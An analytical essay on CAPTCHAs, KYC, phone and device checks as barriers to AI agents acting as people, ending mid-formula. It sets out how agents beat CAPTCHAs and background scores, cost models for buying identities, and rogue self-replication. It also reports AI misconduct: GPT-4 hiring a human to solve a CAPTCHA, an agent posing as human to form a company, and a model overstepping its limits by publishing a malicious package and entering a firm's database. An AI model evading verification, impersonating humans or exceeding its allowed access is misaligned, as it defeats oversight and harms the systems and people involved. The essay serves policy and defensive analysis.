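# Proof of personhood and identity verification as barriers to AI acting as a person

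## What identity checks test, and what it would mean for an AI to act as a person

An identity check is any test that a person must pass before an institution or a website will deal with them. Banks look at passports, websites show picture puzzles, and company registries want a name and address for each founding shareholder. Institutions built these checks to stop human cheats such as fraudsters, money launderers and people who vote twice. AI systems can now browse the web, write to strangers, earn money and spend it, so they face the same checks when they try to do much of what people do in economic and public life. How well the checks work depends partly on computer security and partly on law.

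An AI system may have money and skill, but it has no body, birth record or legal standing. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a developer's account of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. A program can control a cryptocurrency wallet, because that requires only the key, and it could pay for its own computing, since some services accept cryptocurrency. But it could not open a bank account in its own name, because no registry has recorded a name for it. It also could not form a company, sign a lease or sit on a town council. In some of these cases, it lacks a document or a face to show to a camera, though a capable enough program might forge the document and generate the face. In others, the law gives the program no standing, however capable it is.

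### An AI with an owner and an AI without one

Most AI agents work for a user. Qu and colleagues call them delegated programs. The user starts the agent, sets its goal, supplies the accounts and money, and can stop it by taking these away. Denton (2025), in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, describes a Washington Post journalist's agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs without first getting the journalist's confirmation. The agent was at fault, but the customer was clearly the journalist, whose money it spent and whom everyone involved could find.

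The remaining task with an agent like this is to trace it to its owner. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists "Traceable Identity" among its principles for managing the risks of AI agents, alongside auditability and "least privilege", the rule that a program should have no more access than its task requires.

An AI acts as a person when it does what law or custom reserves for people, such as holding an account, making a contract or holding office, without a human deciding for it. Qu and colleagues describe a system that could try this, which they call a self-sovereign agent. It earns and spends its own resources, works without continuing human participation, adapts when conditions change, and can copy itself between computers so that no single party can easily shut it down. They think such agents could exist soon, and attribute the current lack of full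 examples to the difficulty of earning a steady income. An agent could meet this definition without rebelling against its owner, who might lose interest, disappear, or release it as an experiment and walk away.

Some cases fall between an agent with an owner and an agent without one. *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), an article by Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network in ACAMS Today, a magazine for specialists in financial crime, describes a hypothetical agent told to design the most appealing shoe. The agent concludes that sales would be the best proof of appeal, so it forms a company to sell shoes and opens bank accounts to collect the money, passing itself off as a human each time. A person made the original request, but no human decided to form a company. If a bank looked for the human in charge, it would find someone who might not have known the company existed.

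An AI without an owner is the hard case because it has no identity documents to show, whereas an agent with an owner can use the owner's. It also undermines the deterrent behind the checks. A bank that uncovers a fraud can ordinarily hope to trace the name on the account to someone who fears prison, and Knobel points out in ACAMS Today that no such fear restrains an AI.

### What a check can test

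Nearly all identity checks test for one or more of five properties. The simplest is that a human is there, which a ticket site tests before selling concert seats by showing a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. The second is which human it is, which a bank checks by matching a passport to the name on an application. The third is uniqueness. A polling clerk crosses voters off the register so that each person counts only once. The fourth is bodily presence, which a banking app tests by asking the customer to turn their head in front of the phone while software looks for signs of a live face. The fifth is legal standing. A sixteen-year-old who walks into a bank with a valid passport and asks for a mortgage has the other four properties, but the bank will refuse because the applicant is too young.

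Something can have one of these properties without the others. A company has legal standing but no body. A scan of a stolen passport shows which human the document describes, but not whether that human is present. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential designed to show that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. The issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential, so a website can still limit everyone to a single account. In the paper, "person" means a human being, which lawyers call a natural person. The law also recognises legal persons, such as companies, which can own property and make contracts.

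Many common checks test none of the five directly. Texting a code to a phone shows that the visitor controls that phone number, and the check relies on numbers being hard enough to get that few people will have hundreds. A small charge to a payment card works in much the same way, and also relies on whatever the card's issuer did to verify the customer's identity.

An AI without an owner fails the five tests for different reasons, some of which will last longer than others. Good enough imitation can pass a website's check for human behaviour, and imitation improves with every generation of models. To pass as a particular human, the AI needs an official record, such as one made at a birth or a border, so it must invent one or take somebody else's. Because software is easy to copy, one actor could pose as many separate participants, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. The rule that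 each human counts once exists to stop this. A body is easier to fake through a camera, which transmits only an image, than in person. Legal standing is not an ability, and an AI that passes for a certain woman in Leeds is using her standing rather than acquiring its own.

### The argument that the checks will hold

The case for identity checks as a barrier to AI has five premises:

1. Checks guard the accounts, contracts and offices that matter.
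2. These checks test for something that an AI lacks.
3. An AI cannot fake what it lacks.
4. An AI cannot borrow it from a human.
5. The routes that no check guards are not enough.

If all five are true, an AI cannot act as a person on a scale that matters.

Denton comes close to asserting the first and the last. He writes that "AI systems without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale", at least in today's economy. Payments run through a fairly small number of banks, card networks and exchanges, which can see and block transactions. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which legally require these firms to establish who a customer is before serving them, already rely on this. He thinks enforcement can be imperfect as long as it creates enough friction. He answers the objection that an AI could use cryptocurrency by saying that hiring and purchasing still mostly involve the regulated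 system, and that cryptocurrency has to be converted into ordinary money somewhere. But he also proposes new controls, including a register of agent-controlled wallets and caps on agents' spending, which suggests that he does not think the existing checks are sufficient.

Adler and colleagues supply the best support for the second and third premises. They argue that AI has two lasting deficits: it cannot convincingly mimic people offline, and it cannot break the best cryptography. On their account, only people can obtain a credential that requires an appearance in person or the inspection of a physical document and is then secured by sound cryptography. The argument covers only checks with an offline step, and they call CAPTCHAs inadequate against sophisticated AI and want standard-setters to reconsider how far they trust selfies as proof of identity. They claim less about borrowed credentials,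 saying only that bad actors would find it difficult to collect many. Cryptography can show which key signed a message, but not who told the key's holder what to sign.

The doubts come mostly from people who study whether an AI could escape control and keep itself going. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, argued that the field was neglecting this danger and that governments needed a nonproliferation treaty before it was too late. That year METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an analysis of what it called rogue replication, in which AI systems copy themselves and operate outside human control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on METR's work, reported that models could already do many of the necessary tasks, such as finding computing resources online and setting up basic servers. It reported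 that they still could not pass identity verification, keep copies running robustly, or get past realistic security, though lists of what models cannot do tend to go out of date quickly.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute, tracks how well AI models perform simplified versions of the tasks they would need to copy themselves across the internet. These include passing know-your-customer (KYC) checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On eleven of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves and staying installed. The institute thought real-world success was unlikely then. The 60% figure combines several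 kinds of task, so it is not a pass rate for KYC checks. Stronger models have also appeared since, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, describes one of the company's newer models opening a real email account and a software-registry account unaided.

The argument looks weakest where an AI can use a human to pass the check. Denton himself mentions that in 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker through Taskrabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. Knobel points out that Britain's form for founding a company requires the name and address of each initial shareholder, and an AI has no formal way to get an official name or address. It could supply false ones with a fabricated passport image where everything happens online, or hire a nominee where somebody has to appear in person. Knobel notes that a nominee at least involves one human,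 if only in name, and proposes that countries hold that person liable.

Qu and colleagues dispute the last premise. They concede that an agent with money is still vulnerable while it depends on one host or one "identity-gated account", because closing the account stops the agent whatever its balance. But they argue that an agent can avoid this by copying itself. If it can pay several providers in cryptocurrency and move its keys and memory between them, it can lose any single account and keep running. They conclude that central control affects how common such agents are, but not whether they can exist.

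This contradicts Denton less than it seems to. He claims that checks limit scale, and a control that keeps such agents rare achieves most of what he wants. The remaining disagreement is over whether a few agents could do serious harm, as Qu and colleagues believe, citing early malware and botnets. Computing power is relevant here because an AI becomes more conspicuous as it rents more, and a government can require large providers to ask who is buying. But many small firms and private sellers also sell suitable processors, and an AI could hire a human to buy one in a shop.

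### What an accepted identity costs

The premises about faking and borrowing are already false as absolute claims, since one hired worker or one accepted forgery refutes them. But the conclusion is about scale, so it holds if identities are too expensive to get and keep in the numbers an AI would need. Suppose each attempt at a check costs *c* and passes with probability *p*. Getting one success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so an accepted identity costs *c*/*p* on average. If institutions find and shut down a share *q* of the identities each month, replacing the losses costs *q* × *c*/*p* per month for each identity held.

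Suppose each attempt to pass an identity check costs $20 and one in ten succeeds, so an accepted identity costs $200 on average. If banks close a quarter of the accounts opened this way every month, replacing them costs an average of $50 per account per month. An AI keeping a hundred accounts would pay about $20,000 to get them and $5,000 a month to maintain them. Replacing the 25 accounts it loses each month would take about 250 attempts, and the 225 failures would be hard for banks to overlook.

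If banks halve the pass rate to one in twenty, an identity costs $400 and its upkeep rises to $100 a month. If they instead leave the pass rate alone and close half the accounts each month rather than a quarter, upkeep also rises to $100, but the first purchase still costs $200. An account that brings in $80 a month was profitable before but loses money under either change. Checks when an account is opened and policing afterwards can therefore substitute for each other, at least where the AI's purpose is income.

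Qu and colleagues use a similar threshold: an agent funds itself when its expected revenue at least covers what it spends on running the model, tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Their sum does not list identities separately, so *q* × *c*/*p* would have to be added. They also hold that a family of copies survives if new copies start up faster than others shut existing ones down. In the example, the corresponding condition for identities is 25 new accounts a month.

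The formula treats *p* as fixed, but a real bank that has caught a forged face once will look for it again, so the hundredth identity probably costs more than the first. The formula also ignores whatever is in an account when the bank closes it. If banks closed a quarter of accounts each month, only about 3% would last a year (0.75^12). That loss rate would be tolerable for a spammer but not for a company that keeps its savings in one account.

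This measure is useful because it puts invented people and hired ones on the same scale. A forger pays little per attempt but often fails, while someone who hires a human to take the check rarely fails, and *c* is then mostly the human's fee. Where the law admits only humans to an office, an AI applying in its own name has a *p* of zero however much it spends, so it would have to use somebody else's name.

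## CAPTCHAs and other tests for telling a human from a program

A CAPTCHA is often the first check an AI meets online. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In Alan Turing's original test, a human judge tries to work out whether an unseen correspondent is a machine. A CAPTCHA uses a computer as the judge, so a website can test millions of visitors at very little cost.

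Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford set out the idea in 2003 in *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security*. A website's computer can mark a puzzle that computers cannot solve because it starts from the answer. It picks a word, distorts an image of it, and checks whether the visitor types the same word. The defence works only until someone writes a program that reads distorted words. Cryptographers similarly rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, but relying on CAPTCHAs is riskier because a whole industry is working to make programs good at what people can do.

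Websites now use three kinds of test. Puzzles set the visitor a task, such as picking out the traffic lights in a grid of photographs. Background scoring uses software on the page to estimate how suspicious a visit is without setting a task, based on how the visitor moves and types, the browser, and the reputation of the account or network address. Device checks require the visitor to have a certain kind of hardware, usually a phone that its maker or Google can recognise as genuine.

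Only a minority of CAPTCHAs now use puzzles. Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Gates*, searched the front pages of 350,174 popular websites for four leading CAPTCHA services and found at least one on 35,786. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors without showing them a puzzle, was on 67% of these sites. The older reCAPTCHA v2, which can show image grids, was on 25%. The true totals must be higher, since websites usually put CAPTCHAs on sign-up and payment pages, which the search did not cover.

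### From distorted text to logic puzzles

The first CAPTCHAs used distorted text because software of the time could read clean print but struggled with warped letters. Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik published a method for breaking one such test in 2003, the same year as the founding CAPTCHA paper. Neural networks later made distorted text ineffective as a test. Ousat and colleagues cite attacks with success rates above 94%, and by then programs could read some distorted text better than people could.

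Designers moved to photographs because they assumed a program could not recognise a bus or a bridge in an arbitrary street scene. Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, trace how this assumption failed. In 2016 researchers used a program to pass 71% of reCAPTCHA's image challenges and 84% of Facebook's. In 2020 another team's program passed 83% of reCAPTCHA's, in about 20 seconds each. In 2024 a third team trained a program on 14,000 reCAPTCHA images, and it solved the image-classification puzzles almost every time, though only for the 13 kinds of object in the training set.

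The next generation of puzzles added rules and spatial reasoning, such as turning an object until it faces the right way. *CaptchaAgent* (2026) describes this as a shift from "hard-to-read" to "hard-to-reason" problems. Language models weakened this defence as well. Oedipus, a system that split each puzzle into smaller steps for a language model, solved 63.5% of puzzles on average but needed more than 100 seconds for each.

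Most of these attacks each worked on only one family of puzzles, so a website could recover by switching to another. General-purpose models made switching less useful. Halligan, a solver that Xiwen Teoh and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2025, treats a puzzle as a search. OpenAI's GPT-4o looks at the screen, proposes an action towards the goal, looks at the result and tries again. Salman and Bicakci report that Halligan passed 60.7% of puzzles across 26 families without special training on any of them, at $2.40 per hundred solutions. But visual noise or an advertising banner cut its success rate by 15 to 50 percentage points.

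### What recent models can solve

In early 2026, Liu, Luo and colleagues tested newer models on an existing set of logic puzzles (*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*). GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro always found the right animal in a set of pictures. On Bingo, where the solver must swap two cells of a grid to complete a line, leading models passed 80 to 90% of the time. The researchers saw why when they followed one agent through a puzzle. It read the grid, listed the possible swaps, and clicked two cells, and it could check each step before taking the next.

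They then designed puzzles that do not break down so easily. In some, the answer appears only through movement, so no single screenshot contains it. In others, the solver must count holes, work out how a box folds, or drag the pieces of a jigsaw. On 27 new puzzle families, humans passed 98.8% of the time and averaged 31 seconds. The best model, GPT-5.2, passed 5.9% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro passed 1.3%. More reasoning helped only slightly, raising Gemini 3 Flash from 0.6% on its lowest reasoning setting to 3.2% on its highest.

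Liu and colleagues chose the puzzle families partly because they were hard for AI. They kept a family only if Gemini 3 Flash passed fewer than 30% of a pilot set and people passed more than 90% of a sample. That is a sensible way to build a defence, but the results do not measure how hard a typical new puzzle is for AI, because the main test excluded the families that Gemini passed more often. The models tested date from about the end of 2025, and there seem to be no published results for late-2026 models on the same families.

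Two later benchmarks are broader. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, June 2026) tested eight models on ten puzzle families, first marking only the final answer and then, for eight of the families, also checking how the model had reached it. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, September 2026) tested models on 4,000 puzzles of 20 types and had two people attempt the same puzzles through the same interface.

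| Test | Puzzles | Humans | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halligan, 2025 | 26 families | – | 60.7% |
| Liu and colleagues, existing puzzles | Bingo, animal selection | – | 80–100% for leading models |
| Liu and colleagues, new puzzles | 27 families | 98.8% | 0.9–5.9% |
| Song and colleagues, answer only | 10 families | – | 9.4–90.0% |
| Song and colleagues, answer and process | 8 families | – | 1.3–45.0% |
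| Zhang and colleagues | 20 types | 94.1% | 49.4–69.2% for closed models |

The type of puzzle explains much of this spread. In Song and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90% overall and read distorted text perfectly, but passed only 55.5% of puzzles that required clicking icons in a given order. The age of the models also matters. GPT-4o was already old when Halligan appeared, while Zhang and colleagues tested closed models ranging from Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, to the newer GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

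The interface between the model and the web page also affects the score. Liu and colleagues mostly used Browser-Use, a program that gives a model a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and fields. Zhang and colleagues instead had models click at exact points on the screen. They note that Browser-Use cannot handle some puzzles that need fine control, and that on another benchmark every agent using it scored zero on six of the 18 puzzle types. But the models would still have scored low on the 27 new families with a better interface. When Liu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 through three different agent programs on a smaller set of their puzzles, it scored 0%, 1.5% and 4.4%.

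Models sometimes fail CAPTCHAs because they don't submit an answer, which has little to do with seeing or reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that a small untrained model, with nine billion parameters, passed 11.4% of puzzles. It averaged 56.6% on the four types that submit themselves once the solver has acted, but no more than 0.5% on any of the sixteen that require pressing a submit button. It failed mostly because it didn't finish the puzzles, and a little training fixed that.

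Scores fall the most when the test also checks how the puzzle was solved. In Song and colleagues' stricter version, a right answer counts only if the recorded clicks and drags fit a plausible way of solving the puzzle. On the eight puzzle families where they could compare scores with and without this check, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88.0% to 23.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 71.3% to 45.0%. This suggests that websites could still catch many agents by looking at how they solve a puzzle. However, none of the models had practised under these rules, and practice has made a large difference elsewhere.

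### Solvers that learn

Training on 12,000 worked puzzles raised the score of Zhang and colleagues' small model from 11.4% to 70.5%. They then had it attempt more puzzles and rewarded it using the same program that marks the answers. This brought the score to 71.7%, higher than all three closed models. With five tries at each puzzle, the version from the first round of training solved 86%. Untrained versions with 27 and 35 billion parameters did no better than the small model had before training.

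This matters for the 27 new families because Liu and colleagues use software to generate nearly all their puzzles and mark the answers. They present the almost unlimited supply as a strength, since solvers cannot memorise the answers. But anyone with the same software, or a good copy of it, could also use it to generate and mark unlimited training puzzles for a model, much as Zhang and colleagues did with their own puzzles. Nobody seems to have tried this on the new families, so how far a model would improve is unknown.

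A CAPTCHA solver can also learn while solving puzzles. Salman and Bicakci combined a fast image recogniser with a slower general model that takes over when the recogniser has low confidence. The recogniser then trains on the slower model's answers. The combined system reached 85.4% accuracy across 16 kinds of object, and it usually learned a new kind after one or two puzzles.

They also tested the solver against countermeasures a website might use. Tiny changes to the images, chosen to fool the recogniser, cut its accuracy from 83% to zero. The slower model could still identify most of the altered images, and retraining the recogniser on its answers raised accuracy to 65%. When they simulated a year of monthly image changes, the solver recovered every time. A real website could also change the type of puzzle or block the visitor. Still, the experiment suggests that a program which fails today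 may later succeed without anybody rewriting it.

### The price of a pass

The previous section measured a check by *c*/*p*, the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. For most CAPTCHAs, this is very low. Ousat and colleagues tested seven paid CAPTCHA-solving services, some apparently using human workers and some using software. They charge between $0.10 and $5.00 per thousand CAPTCHAs. All seven passed reCAPTCHA v2 in each of 100 trials. Only two offered to solve hCaptcha, a rival product. On its harder puzzles, one passed every time and the other 58% of the time.

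In the earlier example, an AI made 1,000 attempts to get 100 accounts. If each attempt began with a CAPTCHA that these services could solve, solving them would add at most $5 to a bill of $20,000.

The 27 new families would cost more to attack. Liu and colleagues argue that attacking them would be "financially ruinous", noting that GPT-5.2 cost about $3,122 in their tests and passed only 5.9%. But an attacker would not choose the most expensive model. Gemini 3 Flash attempted the main set of 519 puzzles for $6.50 and passed 3.2%, or about 40 cents per success. That is at least 80 times what the commercial services charge for an ordinary CAPTCHA, but still far less than most accounts are worth. The failure rate is a better protection than the cost, because Gemini fails about 30 times for each success, and a website can notice 30 failures and block the visitor.

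Liu and colleagues also say that machine success rates must fall to nearly zero, because a single success may expose sensitive data. This is right for a site where one intruder can do great harm, but a site that mainly needs to avoid thousands of fake accounts can tolerate some successes, as long as they are slow or expensive. hCaptcha reports that its product regularly reduced the total volume of attacks by 70 to 90% in 2026. The company benefits from a high figure, but the claim is plausible, since many attackers will move to an easier target. An AI that needs only a handful of accounts has less reason to give up.

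### Background scores

Google cites the failure of image puzzles as a reason for moving to background scores. Roy (2026), a Google engineer, writes in *How Google Cloud Fraud Defense Leverages AI/ML to Protect The Internet* that advances in computer vision let adversaries "easily identify traffic lights". He describes a group of models that each specialise in one kind of evidence, such as the reputation of the visitor's address, behaviour on the page, or the device. Fast models assess the current visit. Slower ones analyse behaviour over many visits, and Google uses their results to train models that need less computation and can respond in time. The website receives a single score, sometimes with a reason such as "Suspicious browsing behavior", and its operator chooses the threshold for acting on it.

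reCAPTCHA v3 gives each visitor a score from 0 to 1, with a default pass mark of 0.5. The commercial services did much worse on it than on puzzles. Of the seven that Ousat and colleagues tested, three never reached the pass mark, the best reached it 63% of the time, and the average was 23%. The researchers think this is because a service working from its own computers can send back the answer to a puzzle but cannot supply the visitor's history.

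Researchers tested whether AI agents, which operate the browser themselves, could pass reCAPTCHA v3. They changed only the browser each agent used and gave each combination 20 attempts. In a freshly installed browser, or one signed in to a new Google account, all four agents scored 0.1 and were rejected every time. In a browser with a long-standing account and a record of ordinary use, the same agents scored between 0.7 and 1.0 on successful runs, and each passed at least 18 of its 20 attempts. The few failures occurred when an agent did not finish logging in.

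Changing the language model did not change the score. In another experiment with 100 attempts per combination, agents completed between 55% and 99% of logins, but every completed login scored at least 0.9. Earlier researchers had beaten the same system, with success rates of up to 99.6%, by training programs to imitate human mouse movements, but these agents had no such training. At least on these test sites, the score depended mainly on whether the browser and account had a normal history, and only loosely on whether a human was using them at the time.

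Cloudflare's Turnstile, a background check of the browser, admitted one agent in every browser, rejected another in all of them, and admitted the other two when they used an ordinary copy of Chrome. For these agents, the result depended on whether the browser was genuine and how the agent operated it. In July 2026 Cloudflare added a product that, according to *Cloudflare Precursor* (2026), collects signals across a whole visit, so an agent has to look human for longer than a single check.

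Comparisons between products are hard to trust because the people who run them often have a product to sell. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compared reCAPTCHA v3, hCaptcha, FingerprintJS Pro, Turnstile and Roundtable's own Proof of Human, and found significant differences in how well they caught agents. Such differences are believable, since Ousat and colleagues, who were not promoting a product, also found sharp ones. The ranking deserves more suspicion, because a company that designs a test can choose agents that its own product is good at catching. A small number of runs also cannot establish a low failure rate. If a system caught an agent in 20 out of 20 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

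An AI without an owner starts with no account history, so a background score is an obstacle to it. It would have to build up an ordinary-looking past or get hold of someone else's. But Ousat and colleagues found that one established browser worked for different agents and on several of their test sites. An attacker therefore has to establish a browser only once and can reuse it for many visits, whereas a puzzle has to be solved on every attempt. The researchers recommend tying trust to a device or account that an attacker cannot easily move.

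### Checking the phone

In April 2026, Google made reCAPTCHA part of a larger product called Google Cloud Fraud Defense. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) describes the product as a way to manage AI agents as well as people. A shop can admit a customer's shopping agent and block other programs. If a visit looks fraudulent, the shop can require a human to step in, using a new test that Google calls an "AI-resistant challenge".

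The challenge is a QR code that the user has to scan with a smartphone. heise online's *Instead of picture puzzles* gives the example of a shop showing the code to a customer who places a risky order. According to Google's help page, an Android phone needs a recent version of Google Play services, the company's background software, and an iPhone or iPad needs iOS or iPadOS 15 or later. The page describes the check as experimental.

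Security engineers call this check device attestation or remote attestation. In general, a phone contains a secret key that its owner cannot easily copy. The phone uses the key to sign a statement about its hardware and software, and a remote server checks the signature against the manufacturer's or Google's records. If somebody has replaced the operating system, the phone cannot produce an acceptable statement. A program on a rented server cannot produce one at all, even if it can solve puzzles well.

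But the signature proves only that an approved phone took part, not who held it, whether that person understood what they were approving, or whether anyone held it at all. Zhen says that the challenge is meant to "prove human presence", which claims too much. He also says that it should make automated fraud "economically unviable", which better describes what it might achieve. The strength of the check depends mostly on how many visits each phone can approve. If an eligible phone costs $100 and approves 10,000 visits, it adds one cent to the cost of each. If Google let each phone approve only ten visits a day, the same 10,000 visits would take one phone nearly three years, and anyone who wanted them sooner would have to buy more phones.

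It also shuts out people without a compatible phone. heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA* points out that Play services normally come only with Google's official version of Android. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Doctorow (2026) objects in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible* that companies will be able to block people who use independent versions. Many of these people chose those versions to avoid tracking and advertising. People with an old phone, or none, have the same problem.

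Google's help page offers visual and audio challenges to anyone who cannot use the phone check. This answers part of the objection, but a program can request those challenges too. If a website accepts either, the phone check is little stronger than the challenges. If Google removes them to keep programs out, it will exclude the people Doctorow is worried about.

Google has also tried checking that the visitor has a body. *Google wants you to prove you're human with a controversial new reCAPTCHA* (McNeal, July 2026) described an experimental challenge that uses a webcam to record the visitor's hand as they wave or make another gesture. *Google testing controversial webcam-based reCAPTCHA that asks for a hand scan* (James, 2026) reported that the software maps 21 points on the hand and that testers had beaten it with a stock photograph. Google may well fix this before a full release. Here too,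 visitors who cannot make the gesture get the older visual and audio challenges.

### Whether a new gap can always be found

Companies that sell these tests tend to say that AI will always differ from people in some way that a test can detect. hCaptcha expects the differences to "remain useful in detection for years to come". Liu and colleagues make a similar argument about what they call the "cognitive gap" between human intuition and the step-by-step planning of AI agents. Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* goes further, arguing that AI reaches human-level answers by measurably different processes and that this difference will grow as models get larger.

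The evidence supports a weaker version of this claim: some usable difference between people and programs will probably remain for a while yet. More than twenty years after the first CAPTCHA, researchers could still invent 27 kinds of puzzle that nearly everyone could solve but leading models could not. Song and colleagues' results also fit Roundtable's argument, since models that gave the right answer often failed when the way they solved the puzzle also counted.

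A difference between people and programs is useful to a website only if it shows up within seconds, through a mouse or a touchscreen, in almost everyone, including people who are old, tired, disabled or new to computers. Even the two people in Zhang and colleagues' study failed about 6% of the puzzles. Designers cannot just make puzzles harder, because beyond some point harder puzzles turn away more customers than programs. As models improve, the set of tasks that are easy for nearly all people and hard for all programs is likely to shrink, even if it never disappears.

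Tests that rely on differences in process have a further weakness, because a website receives only clicks, movements and timings, and a program can learn to produce convincing ones without thinking like a person. Researchers did this years ago against an earlier version of Google's score by training programs to imitate mouse movements. A defender can respond by keeping its measurements secret and changing them often, which is likely to prolong the contest but does not ensure that the defender will always win.

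How long each gap lasts also matters more than whether another one exists. If designers need six months to develop, test and roll out a new puzzle, and an attacker needs two weeks to train a solver, the puzzle will protect websites for only a small part of its life. The evidence on training suggests that attackers can train solvers quickly once they have enough examples. The claim that CAPTCHAs can "evolve in lockstep" with AI is weakest on this point, because people would have to find new gaps about as fast as programs learn to close them.

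Even if no program could solve a CAPTCHA, a program could still get past it by sending it to a person, as GPT-4 did in 2023. The test checks whether a human solved the puzzle, but not whom that human is working for.

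## Email, phone and payment checks, and AI agents that tried to pass them alone

A visitor who gets past the CAPTCHA usually has to give an email address, and often a phone number or payment card too. Websites ask for these because they are harder to get than a name typed into a form, and because another company has usually already dealt with the person behind them. Email is the weakest check, since many providers offer free addresses. A mobile number costs a little money, and many countries require phone companies to see identification before selling a SIM card. A payment card is stronger still because the bank does its own checks on the cardholder.

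Each company therefore relies on another company's check. The website relies on the email provider, which may rely on the phone company, which may have looked at a passport. People who already own a phone hardly notice this chain. An AI without an owner has to start from the beginning. It needs money to get a phone number, a phone number to get an email address, and an email address to open the website account.

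### One account on a software registry

Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, went through this sequence in July 2026. Anthropic had given it a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model breaks into a made-up company's computers to find a hidden piece of data. The model was told in the instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercise.

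Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers 1,881 actions of the run. Within about the first 70, the model had reached the real internet and decided to publish a malicious program on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, and wait for its target to install it. It first published something at about action 1,400, after spending most of the intervening time trying to sign up for the PyPI account it needed.

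The first obstacle was a CAPTCHA. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026), quoting a TechCrunch report, says that the model spent pages 45 to 140 of the transcript building a program to solve it. PyPI then required an email address to verify the account. The model tried many email providers over about 200 actions and ran into a phone number requirement. It found no free number that worked, so it tried to get money to buy one through online payment processors and by searching for cryptocurrency, but failed. The search for a number and the money to buy one took about 260 actions.

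Eventually the model went back a step and found a free, disposable email service that required less and that PyPI had not blocked. But it met the CAPTCHA again when it tried to log back in, and again when it returned to its first account to add the new address. According to a press account quoted in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026), it went over the same images, looking for the shape that did not match, until the challenge expired. It got through after working out that it had been answering too slowly. The transcript runs to 1,022 pages, according to *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026). CAPTCHAs took up about 270 of them if the three stretches that TechCrunch mentions do not overlap.

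The model never obtained a phone number or a means of payment, so it could not pass the checks that required them. The CAPTCHAs and PyPI's list of blocked email services only delayed it.

Anthropic says that PyPI's security systems automatically removed the program after about an hour. Hakan (2026) checked PyPI's public log for *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, and found that the registry had quarantined the package within 18 minutes. According to the web address of Hakan's article in the Austrian newspaper Der Standard, someone from Vienna stopped it. These accounts may be compatible, since a registry can act on an outsider's report as well as on its own scans, and can quarantine a package before deleting it.

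Even so, 15 outside systems had installed the program by then. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages to examine them. One company's scanner leaked its access credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. The model was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

Removing an account quickly does less good when the account needs to exist only briefly. The earlier calculation treated the loss of accounts as a monthly running cost, which fits an AI that covers its expenses with what its accounts earn. Mythos 5 needed its account for only minutes. To stop such a user, a website has to rely mainly on checks at sign-up, or on a delay before a new account can do anything dangerous. For example, a registry could hold a newcomer's first package for a day while it scans the package, though honest newcomers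 would have to wait too.

### What a phone number costs

The phone number that stopped Mythos 5 was probably worth less than a dollar. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which researchers at the University of Cambridge introduced in *Science* in December 2025, tracks what sellers in each country's market charge for the text-message code that activates a new account on more than 500 platforms. Over the year to July 2025, the average price of a code was $4.93 for a Japanese number, $3.24 for an Australian one, 26 cents for an American one, 10 cents for a British one and 8 cents for a Russian one.

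A thousand accounts would therefore cost about $4,930 with Japanese numbers and $80 with Russian ones. If each of the 1,000 attempts in the earlier example needed a new phone number, the numbers would make up between 0.4% and 25% of the $20,000 bill, depending on the country. The price of SIM cards and the rules on who may buy them probably explain much of the gap.

Prices also respond to demand. The Cambridge researchers found that the price of a local account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp in the month before national elections. Both apps can show a user's number to other people, so a foreign number may reveal that someone is only pretending to be local. An AI that needed many accounts in one small country might also raise the price there.

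Mythos 5 had no money, so it could not get past the first step that required payment. It spent a quarter of its transcript on CAPTCHAs, though commercial services solve most of them for half a cent or less, and it could not buy even an eight-cent phone number. An agent that already controls a funded cryptocurrency wallet, like the self-sovereign agents that Qu and colleagues describe, could pay for these services, so the Mythos 5 case is weak evidence about how it would fare.

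### The weakest provider

PyPI had blocked some disposable email services, and one that it had not blocked was enough. The same thing can happen wherever a website accepts evidence from many suppliers. Suppose that a website accepts addresses from a set of email providers, and that provider *i* charges an average of *c*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ for an address, counting failed attempts. An attacker pays the lowest of these figures:

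cost of an address = min over accepted providers of (*c*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

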